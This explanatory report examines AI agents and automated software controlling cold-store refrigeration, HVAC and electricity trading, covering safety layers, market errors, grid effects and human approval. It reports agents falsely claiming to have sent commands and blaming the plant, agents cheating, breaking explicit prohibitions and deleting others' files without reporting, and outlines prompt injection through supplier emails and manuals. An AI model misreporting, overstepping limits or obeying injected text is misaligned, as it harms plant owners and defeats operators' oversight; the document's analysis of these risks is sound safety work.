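In the worst case, an agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported making five changes, and gave confirmation readings for four of them. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. If an agent at the example cold store had falsely reported restarting the compressors, the food would have warmed from −22 to about −18.5 °C over the same 3 hours and 10 minutes, leaving roughly half an hour before it reached the limit. Operators therefore need to see the equipment's own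 measurements. Joo and Kim recommend treating the safety layer's log as the record of what happened.

The researchers also found that agents rarely looked up lessons from past incidents. In 80 diagnosis trials on recorded plant data, agents searched the operating journal only four times. When they were given the relevant lesson in the prompt, they used it. A note about a dangerous restart in a maintenance log would therefore give little protection, even if the agent had permission to read it.

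### How much evidence comes from real buildings

Live tests like this are rare. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Fifteen dealt with control, and 12 of those used only simulations. One used past data from a commercial building, and the other two reported on the same trial in a real office. The reviewers classed none of the 66 as ready for industry, three as close to ready and 63 as research only.

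*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an office trial that covered about seven and a half weeks in two periods. A language model chose temperature setpoints using sensor readings, overhead heat maps and comments from the occupants. Energy use fell by 47.9%, and dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3%. These are large gains, but they come from one office, where a bad setpoint causes only discomfort. A chiller controller tested in a simulation calibrated to a real plant improved on an expert's settings by only 1.9%.

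Neubauer and colleagues favour bounded uses of language models, such as tidying up sensor names, finding answers in manuals and proposing slow adjustments to a conventional controller that makes the final decision. They favour these uses because the models' recommendations can change from run to run, their explanations can be persuasive but wrong, and their responses can take seconds or minutes. They also point out that the control prototypes had no formal layer of limits between the model and the equipment.

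The last point is already somewhat out of date. The review covered only peer-reviewed work up to March 2026, so it missed newer designs that do check commands before they reach the plant.

### Checks and fallbacks

ThermoLLM, which its developers have tested only in simulation, uses a language model to control heating and cooling in five zones of an office. Every 15 minutes, the model proposes setpoints for the next 75 minutes. Software checks the whole answer and applies only the first 15 minutes of it. If a value is missing, out of range or contradictory, simple rules immediately take over for that interval, without querying the model again. This happened in about 0.07% of intervals, or roughly once every two weeks.

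A low fallback rate shows that the answers were well formed, but they may still have been poor. In repeated simulations of one June week in Arizona, about 9% of readings in occupied rooms fell outside the comfort range even though every setpoint was permitted. As with the learned controllers in the previous section, limiting the commands did not keep the state of the plant within limits.

To measure how much the results varied, Bhatt and colleagues also ran that week five times with the same model and its randomness setting at zero. ThermoLLM used 304.8 kWh on average, with a standard deviation of 0.27 kWh. DARLIN, another controller built on a language model, averaged 335 kWh with a standard deviation of 35.6 kWh. DARLIN has the model summarise research literature at every step, and small differences in those summaries may have changed its decisions. One successful test of such a controller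 would be weak evidence of how it would perform on the next run.

A stricter check is to test each plan in a simulator first. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used agents to recover two simulated plants from faults. One agent chose the state the plant should move to, and another chose the commands. A simulator ran the commands, and fixed rules checked the result against the plant's interlocks and operating limits. A rejected plan went back to the agents with the reasons for rejection. If they found no acceptable plan in time, a safety fallback took over.

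On a plant that mixes liquids, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. These totals appear to include ten runs per model without a fault. On the five faults alone, the models succeeded in 50 and 41 of 50 runs. On a chemical reactor, they succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 runs. Both are small, older models that the researchers chose for speed and cost.

GPT-4o-mini never left out a device the mixing plant needed, but it switched on others it should have left off. When the main pump was failing, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it kept starting that pump. A list of permitted devices for each plan would block this kind of error. Asking the model to try again was less dependable. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, and no second attempt succeeded after a rejected proposal.

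Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested the approach on physical hardware in an earlier study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. A language model ran two laboratory heaters about as well as a conventional controller, although it sometimes failed to follow instructions. The cycle of checking and retrying was critical to that result.

Simulation can catch only the problems that the simulator models. At Millard, a simulator that modelled the intended defrost sequence, without the programming error, would have shown no problem with the restart that burst the pipe. Simulation also takes time, and the recovery runs took about half a minute to a minute, which is fast enough to respond to a warming cold store but far too slow to stop an ammonia leak or protect a motor.

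### Hostile text in the data

A conventional controller that receives a false price still pursues the same goal. A language model, however, receives both its instructions and its data as text and may fail to distinguish them. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

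An energy agent might read supplier emails, work orders, equipment manuals and market notices, and outsiders can write or alter some of these. An attacker who puts instructions in them does not need a password for the control system, because the agent already has access. Neubauer and colleagues found that few designs check where their text comes from or guard against hostile instructions. Vyas and colleagues list protection against prompt injection among the requirements for industrial use.

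A safety layer like Joo and Kim's would limit the damage because it checks the values regardless of why the agent sent them. A deceived agent could change only the permitted setpoints, within their range and in limited steps. But it could make those changes at the worst time, such as when the store is nearly empty and already close to its limit. The risk grows with the range of text an agent reads and the range of equipment it controls. Owners can reduce it by having one program read outside messages and another, which never sees them, send the commands.

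### How often agents break rules

Agents also break rules when no attacker is involved. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

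Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. An agent told to reduce a warehouse's power use could similarly shut off the forklift chargers that the night shift relies on, without reporting it.

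Some models break rules even after identifying them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted an agent as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test or took an explicitly prohibited action. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions for itself. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

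None of these figures is a failure rate for plant control. A rate of 0.8% would mean about three days of cheating a year, and 8% about 29, only if a day of running a cold store were equivalent to one of Gray Swan's runs, and there is no reason to expect that. An agent may have little reason to cheat if it can meet its savings target honestly, but it may have a reason every afternoon if the target is impossible. The refusals in Joo and Kim's study cannot provide a failure rate either, because those agents did not know the rules in advance.

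*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is a good reason to reject a model that cheats often, but a low cheating rate is a much weaker reason to trust a model with a critical load, because these tests measure cheating and not ordinary mistakes. An agent that passes them all could still misread the manager's sentence about tomorrow's orders.

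## Trading on the spot market without approval

If software stops a compressor by mistake, it can usually correct the mistake by restarting it. A mistaken trade is harder to undo because it leaves the site with a market position, which is the energy the site has bought for a given delivery period minus the energy it has sold. The position stays in force even if the plant's needs change. The site then has to make the opposite trade at whatever price the market offers, or pay the imbalance price on the difference between its position and the energy it actually uses.

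A spot market trade does not affect a site's physical supply of electricity. A cold store that has sold its electricity for the evening can still run its compressors, because the grid delivers whatever the site draws and the site pays later. But the trade can make keeping the food cold very expensive.

### A sale the store cannot honour

Suppose the example cold store has bought 0.4 MW for every hour of the day, and the intraday price for 5 to 8 p.m. rises to €3,000 per megawatt-hour. The stock records show 5,000 tonnes of food at −19 °C, which could go 4.8 hours without cooling. The software sells 1.2 MWh (three hours at 0.4 MW) for €3,600 and stops the compressors at 5 p.m.

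The records are out of date, and only 1,000 tonnes of food are left. After about an hour the food reaches its −18 °C limit and the compressors have to restart. Over the next two hours they use 0.8 MWh that the store has already sold. At an imbalance price of €6,000 per MWh, that costs €4,800, so the store loses €1,200 on the sale.

If the compressors stay off, the store keeps the €3,600. A controller that optimizes only for money therefore has a €4,800 incentive to let the food warm to about −16 °C by 8 p.m. The penalty of €500 per degree-hour used earlier would not prevent this. The violation totals about four degree-hours, two while the food warms and two while it cools again, so the penalty would be roughly €2,000, less than the €4,800 incentive.

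This temptation comes from exposure to the imbalance price, which can exist without a sale. Where the market pays the same imbalance price for unused energy as it charges for a shortfall, a store that had sold nothing could also earn €2,400 an hour by leaving its compressors off. A store that leaves imbalances to its supplier and pays the day-ahead price for whatever it uses is not exposed to the €6,000 price. Giving software a trading account removes that protection, and the sale adds a loss that occurs only if the compressors restart.

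The outcome also depends heavily on the imbalance price, which nobody knew at 5 p.m. The store breaks even at €4,500 per megawatt-hour, and at €200 it would keep €3,440 of its €3,600. If intraday trading for those hours is still open, the store can reduce the uncertainty by buying the energy back as soon as the air warms faster than expected. Buying back two hours at €3,500 per megawatt-hour would cost €2,800 and leave a profit of €800.

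### How orders go wrong

Unit errors, like bad stock data, can cause trading losses. If a program reads the compressors' draw as 400 kW and sends the number 400 to an exchange that trades in megawatts, it offers 400 MW instead of 0.4 MW. Over three hours that is 1,200 MWh, which would cost €7.2 million to buy back at €6,000 per MWh.

A sign error turns a sale into a purchase. The store would then hold 2.4 MWh for the three hours and use none of it. A duplicate occurs when the exchange's confirmation arrives late and the software sends the order again. The store would then have sold 2.4 MWh but owned only 1.2 MWh. The software can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and checking its status before resending it.

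Software can also trade far more electricity than the plant could ever use. A compressor's maximum power limits how much it can consume, but doesn't stop a program from selling 50 MWh and trying to buy it back for less. A program allowed to trade a warehouse's surplus can therefore also speculate, unless its position is limited.

### Finland, November 2023

On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a small trading company, meant to buy electricity in Finland for the next day but instead offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in every hour. According to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?*, the company told the Finnish regulator that human error had made a wind farm's production forecast a thousand times too high, and that a stand-in trader had submitted the bid without knowing about the error. An industry director wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with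 megawatts, but nobody has confirmed that.

Finland was using about 11,000 MW at the time. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) reports that Friday's price fell to −€500 per megawatt-hour from 2 p.m. to midnight and averaged −€203 over the day, compared with €35.28 across the Nordic region.

The bid put Finland's electricity supply at risk, as well as money. According to the Finnish government's account in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023), officials feared that power stations would shut down because they would have had to pay to generate, and that the company would abandon its commitment. Either would have left the country short of electricity in freezing weather. The exchanges refused to correct the bid.

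Finland avoided a shortage mainly because people disregarded the price. The grid operator, Fingrid, asked generators to stay available, and they did. Kinect had committed to deliver about 139,000 MWh and bought back nearly all of it on the intraday market, where offers were around €70 to €80 per MWh. Paying buyers an average of €203 per MWh to take the energy, and then about €75 per MWh to replace it, comes to roughly €39 million. The parent company, World Kinect (2023), expected total costs of $50–55 million, or about €46–50 million. If sellers had asked for close to the intraday cap, replacing the energy would have cost about €1.4 billion.

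Fingrid also asked consumers to behave as on a normal Friday. Its *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023) warned that the prices did not reflect the true state of the system. Many consumers used more anyway, and Suomenmaa reports that Finnish consumption reached its highest level of the year. Fingrid's *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023) reports that consumption was slightly above normal during the day. Fingrid expected it to rise well above normal in the evening, but without much effect on the grid. These figures cover all consumers, so they don't show how much of the increase came from factories.

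Price-driven software would have increased consumption, the opposite of what Fingrid asked. The example store would have earned €2,000 by running its compressors at 400 kW for those ten hours, and more by pre-cooling at full power. The price was a mistake but still binding, so the store's owner would not have considered the extra consumption an error.

The case suggests that a large error can get through when nobody compares an order with the usual size. The Finnish government described the offer as about 100 times larger than normal, so a limit of ten times the usual volume would have blocked it. The limit would have to be a fixed number, because one calculated from the wind forecast would have grown a thousandfold along with the error. The case is poor evidence that software trades worse than people do, because a person sent the bid.

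### Germany, June 2024

Most European countries calculate their day-ahead prices together, so that cheap power in one country can supply another. On 25 June 2024, a technical fault at the exchange EPEX SPOT cut its markets off from this calculation. Molteni (2024), in *Day-ahead power price spreads soar as markets decouple on technical issue*, reports that the exchange held separate auctions for France, Germany, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland, and published the results about three hours late, at 15:06.

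Without the usual imports in the auction, German prices for the next day reached €2,325.83 per megawatt-hour, according to SMARD, the German regulator's market data site. EPEX SPOT (2024) confirmed that it had calculated the prices correctly from the orders it received, so the prices stood. The shortage existed only in the auction, and the official report on the incident, published by the Hungarian exchange HUPX, found no threat to grid security anywhere in Europe.

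Bloomberg (2024) put the losses in German power alone at more than €300 million and named steelmaking among the industries affected. A steelworks that had bought its power in the auction owed the auction price whether or not it used the energy. If it stopped its furnaces, it could only resell the energy, probably for much less once the markets were working together again. On the same terms, the example store would have owed €930 for the worst hour, even with every compressor off. A maximum price in its original order would have protected the store better. The order would have gone unfilled in the expensive hours, leaving the store to buy that energy intraday.

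The fault also left Germany with more than one day-ahead price. Two other exchanges, EXAA and Nord Pool, were unaffected, and SMARD displayed their German prices instead of EPEX SPOT's. A controller that took its prices from SMARD while its supplier billed at the EPEX SPOT price would have run the compressors through the most expensive hours without detecting a problem.

### Checking prices before acting on them

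Both prices would have passed a test against the market's price limits. The Finnish price was at the 2023 floor, and the German price was well below the cap. A better test compares the price with those in neighbouring areas, on other exchanges and on recent days with similar weather. On 24 November 2023, the gap of more than €230 between the Finnish and Nordic averages would have been an obvious warning.

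The test can't show that an unusual price is wrong. The German prices differed sharply from those on the other exchanges, but EPEX SPOT's customers still had to pay them. Software that replaced them with more plausible figures would have planned using prices that nobody had offered its owner.

The safer response is one that causes little harm whether or not the price is genuine. For the example store, this means cooling on its normal schedule, making no new trades and calling a person. If the price is genuine, the store loses some profit. At the Finnish prices, it would have lost only the extra income from pre-cooling, because the normal schedule would have earned most of the €2,000.

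### Limits on orders and positions

Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), which the exchange wrote with about twenty energy companies and traders, sets out controls for automated trading. Its co-authors have an interest in keeping the rules light, but the controls are specific enough to apply to the example store:

| Control | Setting for the store | Error it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order | 0.4 MW | Kilowatts sent as megawatts |
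| Position limit | Purchases minus sales must match planned use | Duplicated orders, wrong signs |
| Price collar | No sale below €0, no purchase above €1,000 | Selling at −€500, buying at any price |
| Order count | 20 orders a day | A loop that keeps sending orders |
| Loss limit | No new sales after losing €1,000 in a day | Repeated bad trades |

These settings are illustrations, and none of them would have prevented the sale in the example. The order was 0.4 MW, the position matched the plan and the price was attractive, but the plan was wrong. Preventing that loss requires a limit based on the plant, such as selling only the energy the store can do without at the worst plausible stock level. With 1,000 tonnes at −19 °C, that is a little under one hour's energy. If the software had sold the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. and waited to measure how fast the food warmed, it would have earned about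 €1,200 instead of losing €1,200. The disadvantage is that the price for the later hours might fall while it waited.

Financial limits must not be able to block cooling. If the food is at its temperature limit and electricity costs €6,000 per MWh, the price collar stops the software from buying. This is safe because the compressors can still run, with the store paying the imbalance price. It would be dangerous if the supervisory controller kept the compressors off because a purchase was refused or the loss limit was exhausted.

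Nord Pool also suggests limiting new software for a trial period, for example to 10% of its intended position during its first 100 hours. This suits a large trader better than a warehouse, because European exchanges generally trade in steps of 0.1 MW, and 10% of the example store's 0.4 MW is only 0.04 MW. The store could instead limit the software to one hour of trading a day. A hundred hours is only about four days, which will probably not include a price spike, so the trial mostly catches faults that appear under ordinary conditions.

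### Stopping the trader

A trading program needs a stop function, which Nord Pool calls a kill functionality, that ends its activity at once. Nord Pool recommends deciding in advance who may use it and who approves the restart, and making sure it still works if the internet connection fails. A milder suspend function prevents new orders but leaves existing ones in the market.

Neither version closes an existing position. If an operator stops the program at 5:30 p.m., the example store is still committed to the electricity sales it made for the period until 8 p.m. Someone has to buy the energy back or accept the imbalance price, and the operator should know which before stopping the program. Stopping the trading program should leave the plant's temperature control running.

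Nord Pool describes a dead-man's switch for sites with nobody at a trading desk. The program regularly prompts the person responsible to confirm that they are there, and it stops trading if nobody answers. This keeps a faulty program from trading all night. But if the program stops before the day-ahead auction and nobody takes over, the store buys nothing for the next day and pays the imbalance price for all 9.6 MWh it uses. That costs €960 at €100 per megawatt-hour, but €57,600 at €6,000. The fallback therefore needs a standing order for the store's normal consumption, or an agreement that the supplier will take over the buying.

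### What EU law requires, and of whom

The EU's main law against abuse in wholesale energy markets is Regulation 1227/2011, known as REMIT. An amendment in 2024 added Article 5a on algorithmic trading, which Nord Pool reproduces. It covers trading in which a computer program decides whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, with "limited human intervention or no such intervention at all". A company that trades this way must:

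- keep its systems resilient, with suitable trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders
- test and monitor the systems, and have a plan for when they fail
- notify its national regulator and ACER
- keep records for five years, which the regulator can use to check the strategies, limits and tests

Article 5a does not require a person to approve each order, so trading without approval is legal if the controls are adequate. Under ACER's current guidance, a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the article as long as the trader carries out the order. The guidance was published in December 2024 and is not legally binding. It is less clear whether the article applies when a person clicks "yes" on every proposal, because the definition of algorithmic trading includes trading with limited human intervention.

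These duties fall on the market participant, meaning the company that trades on the wholesale market. If the example store trades in its own name with bought-in software, Nord Pool interprets the rules as keeping the store fully responsible for the orders, even if the exchange has technically approved the software. The store would need someone who understands the product well enough to question the vendor's tests, which is a demanding requirement for a warehouse. If a supplier or an intermediary trades in its own name, the duties fall on that company instead. A site has no duties under Article 5a if its software only moves consumption to cheaper hours and places no orders.

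A mistaken order can break the law if it gives a false impression of supply or demand, because ACER's definition of market manipulation does not require intent. Penalties vary widely. Lithuania's regulator fined the grid operator Litgrid €21,500 for an exceptionally large sell order placed by mistake in 2022, taking into account that the error was brief and that Litgrid had informed the market (National Energy Regulatory Council, *NERC Imposes €21,500 Fine on Litgrid*, 2026). In Finland, the regulator has proposed a fine of €9.25 million for erroneous orders, according to Energy Trading Regulation's *REMIT Fine in Finland* (2026), which does not name the company. After the 2023 bid error, the Norwegian regulator NVE's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found that the exchange, Nord Pool, had broken none of its obligations under the market-coupling rules.

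REMIT protects the market, and its limits on orders do not cover food temperature. Software could comply with every part of Article 5a and still create a €4,800 incentive to keep the compressors off.

### Australia, where a site can back out

Australia's main electricity market has no day-ahead auction. The market operator, AEMO, sets a new price every five minutes, and a site on a spot-price contract pays for the electricity its meter records. The site has usually bought nothing in advance, so it has nothing to sell back.

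The example store would have saved A$8,120 for each hour its compressors were off at the South Australian peak price of A$20,300 in June 2026. If it had planned to keep them off for three hours but restarted them after one, it would have kept the first hour's saving, paid the current price from then on, and owed nothing for the two hours it failed to deliver.

Every hour of cooling still costs A$8,120, so the temptation to keep the compressors off is the same as in Europe. The Australian design removes the risk of losing money by breaking a commitment, but leaves the store fully exposed to the spot price. A European site can be similarly free to back out, and less exposed to the price, if it leaves the trading to its supplier.

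### When many sites react to the same price

The discussion so far has treated the price as independent of what the store does. When thousands of sites react to the price, they change it, and then react to the new price.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed this feedback. They showed that passing wholesale prices straight to consumers links the market and the physical grid in a closed loop, and that the loop can become unstable if consumers respond too strongly compared with producers. A simple linear version shows why. Let $D_k$ be demand in interval $k$ and $p_k$ the price. Consumers reduce demand by $s$ megawatts for each extra euro, and the operator sets the next price from the demand it has just seen:

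$$D_k = D_0 - s\,p_k, \qquad p_{k+1} = a + b\,D_k$$

If the price starts a distance $x_k$ from its equilibrium, substituting one equation into the other gives

$$x_{k+1} = -\,b\,s\,x_k$$

The minus sign means a price that is too high is followed by one that is too low. Each error is $bs$ times the size of the one before, so the errors shrink if $bs$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose the price rises by €0.10 for each extra megawatt of demand. If consumers cut demand by 5 MW for each euro the price rises, $bs$ is 0.5, and a €50 error shrinks to €25 and then €12.50. If they cut it by 12 MW, $bs$ is 1.2, and the same error grows to €60, €72 and then €86.

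The quantity $bs$ is the consumers' response to price divided by the producers' response, which here is 10 MW per euro. Roozbehani and colleagues use a more general version of this ratio to measure how volatile the system is. Software that makes more factories respond to price increases the ratio, unless producers or batteries become more responsive too.

The argument holds only if consumers respond to a price that the operator set without knowing how they would respond, and do so quickly enough to affect the next price. Even then, the swings can't grow forever, because prices are capped and a compressor that is already off can't reduce its load further.

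Europe's day-ahead auction weakens the feedback because it sets all 96 prices for a day together. If a site submits its flexibility as a bid, for example by offering to buy 0.4 MW only below €300, the auction accounts for the response when it sets the price. The feedback remains when software waits for the published prices and then moves loads for which a supplier has already bought power. The supplier then has too much energy in the expensive hours and too little in the cheap ones, and must trade the difference on the intraday market or settle it at the imbalance price. Australia's five-minute market is closer to the model, although AEMO forecasts demand and so partly anticipates the response.

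### Sudden disconnections in Virginia

Many sites acting together can also disturb the grid physically. Suppose 1,000 cold stores like the one in the example use the same software and the same price threshold. If the price rises above the threshold at 6 p.m., they cut demand by 400 MW at once. If they all restart at 8 p.m. and each run at 800 kW to catch up, demand jumps by 800 MW.

A larger drop in load occurred on 10 July 2024 in Northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. A fault on a 230 kV transmission line briefly disturbed the voltage, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power. The grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of load at once, which its operators had not expected, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The data centres' equipment was protecting itself from the voltage disturbance, not responding to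 electricity prices.

NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that such a loss raises the frequency, because generators suddenly produce more than the grid is using, and the voltage, because less power flows through the lines. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of this much demand. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that operators had to act to bring the voltage down, and that the load stayed off the grid for hours. After several faults in a short time, many of the data centres needed someone to reconnect them by hand.

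*Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW of demand switched to backup power after another line fault on 22 July 2026, the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. PJM brought supply and demand back within its permitted range in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that the standards allow.

These events show that similar equipment with similar settings can disconnect at the same moment, and that a drop of 1,500 MW requires operators to act. They don't show that price-driven software will cause such a drop. Matching the 2024 event would take 3,750 of the example stores, but only 100 plants with 15 MW electric boilers. Responses to day-ahead prices are also easier to foresee than a line fault. In the Finnish episode, ten hours of extreme prices across the country raised consumption to a record for the year but did not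 endanger the grid. However, the consumers were mostly human, and some of them had heard Fingrid's appeal.

### Staggering the response

The simplest remedy is for each site to wait a random time before it acts. If the 1,000 stores spread their stops over 15 minutes, demand falls by about 27 MW a minute instead of 400 MW at once. The average store then runs its compressors for 7.5 minutes longer. This costs it about €34, because it uses that electricity at €787 per megawatt-hour instead of catching up later at €100.

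Restarts need the opposite rule, with the random time only making them earlier. Stopping a few minutes late leaves the food slightly colder, but restarting late may let it warm past its temperature limit. A site can also limit how quickly its power use changes by starting its compressors one at a time, provided it has allowed for the slower recovery. Neither rule should delay a restart when the food is near its limit, or an emergency stop for an ammonia leak.

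Spreading the action over a few minutes softens the jolt to the grid but does little about the price feedback, because just as much load has moved by the next price. To calm the price, fewer sites have to adjust in each interval. If only a share $\alpha$ of the flexible demand responds each time, the linear model becomes

$$x_{k+1} = \big[\,1 - \alpha\,(1 + bs)\,\big]\,x_k$$

With $bs = 1.2$, the factor is −1.2 if everyone responds, and the swings grow. If half respond each time, the factor is −0.1 and a €50 error falls to €5 in one step. The example simplifies a real market, where nobody knows $bs$ exactly and the flexible loads differ, but a modest delay can evidently make a large difference.

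No single site has much reason to accept that delay. Its 0.4 MW hardly affects the price or the grid, and waiting costs it money while the others benefit. A software vendor with hundreds of sites can more easily stagger them, but is also more dangerous if it doesn't, since one faulty update or wrong price could shift all its customers' loads at once. Grid operators could require staggering and ramp limits as a condition for connecting large loads or taking part in demand response. Where there is an auction, submitting the flexibility as bids deals with the price feedback better than any delay, but the sites would still need to stagger their physical switching at the start of each quarter-hour.

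## What human approval secures and where it fails

Sign-off means a person must approve a specific action before the software carries it out, so the action does not happen if nobody responds. Under supervision with a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. An owner can also set limits in advance, for example by permitting any pause in cooling that keeps the food below −19 °C. The software then acts within those limits without asking.

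An approval can go out of date. Suppose that at noon a manager approves a two-hour compressor pause starting at 5 p.m., and trucks collect most of the stock at 3 p.m. The approval is still in force, although the manager based it on a full store. The system should tie each approval to one exact command and request a new one if the command, the stock or the temperature changes.

The case for requiring sign-off depends on the approver having information the software lacks, having time to judge each request and refusing the bad ones. It also depends on the wait for an answer being harmless, which is usually true before the compressors stop but may not be afterwards.

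### What the approver knows

The person approving an action often has information that the control system has no record of. A warehouse manager may know that vaccines have replaced the frozen chips in room 4, that a loading door has jammed open, or that the night shift needs every forklift.

That knowledge helps only if the request shows why it matters. "Raise the room 4 setpoint to −18 °C" looks like a small adjustment, while "Stop cooling room 4 for about four hours" would probably remind the manager of the vaccines. The approver also needs information from outside the software. If the approver and the software rely on the same wrong stock record, the approval adds no protection. The stand-in trader who submitted the mistaken Finnish bid in 2023 didn't know the forecast behind it was wrong.

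Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the wording of a request matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from a simulated office assistant. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
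|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two screens could be chance, since each screen had only 20 volunteers.

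Two thirds of the unsafe requests looked acceptable on their own and broke the restriction only in combination with earlier steps. Compressor pauses can combine in the same way. A two-hour pause is safe for the example store with 1,000 tonnes at −22 °C, but a second one takes the food past its limit if the store hasn't cooled down again. An approver who sees only the second request has no reason to refuse it.

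### 1,920 decisions a day

A site with 20 controllable loads, each needing a decision every 15 minutes, has 1,920 decisions a day, or one every 45 seconds. Approving them at 33.2 seconds each would take 17.7 hours. The short description would reduce that to 8.7 hours, but volunteers who saw it approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

These totals are close to a worst case, because most decisions leave a load as it is. If each load changes four times a day and only changes need approval, the manager handles 80 requests a day, which takes about 44 minutes. The manager could also approve the next day's entire schedule once the day-ahead prices are out. One signature would then cover all 1,920 decisions, and the manager would in practice be checking the limits behind the schedule rather than the individual decisions.

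The number of requests also affects how carefully people read them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each request making the next review a little weaker. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling computer files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among those 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. The study collected only failures, so it doesn't show how often failures occur under automatic approval.

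### Whether people refuse bad requests

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Refusing sign-off usually takes extra effort too. An operator can approve a pause with one click, but refusing it may mean finding another way to save the money.

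*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared human approval with limits set in advance. 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to people, including all seven, they blocked 53.9%.

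A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the excessive actions. Rules set to "never" blocked every action they covered, so limits set in advance protected people who were willing to commit to them. All three groups reported feeling in control.

One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved and few would consider harmful. People who reviewed each action individually still approved about a third of the other six.

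Neither experiment reproduces the rarity of bad requests, which is the hardest feature of plant work. If one request in a thousand would harm the food, a site with 1,920 requests a day would get about two harmful ones. At the error rates of Hossain and colleagues' best screen, the approver would catch one or two of them and also refuse about 270 good requests. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be justified, so the approver would probably learn to stop refusing. Alarm fatigue develops in much the same way, as operators who hear many false alarms stop responding to real ones.

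Evidence also suggests that professionals do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. A refrigeration engineer responsible for the stock may therefore catch more errors than these volunteers did. The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

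An expert's advantage may fade, however, if the software does most of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, but it is a position paper and gives no industrial figures. Many plants do seem to have little capacity for manual operation. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The figure doesn't show whether automation was the cause.

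A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the software is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. An owner who stops requiring sign-off because the night operator has approved the last 500 requests may be relying on approvals the operator gave without reading the requests.

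### Why Google stopped relying on recommendations

In 2016, Google and DeepMind gave data-centre operators software that recommended cooling settings, which the operators then applied themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly, with new actions every five minutes, though operators could take back control at any time.

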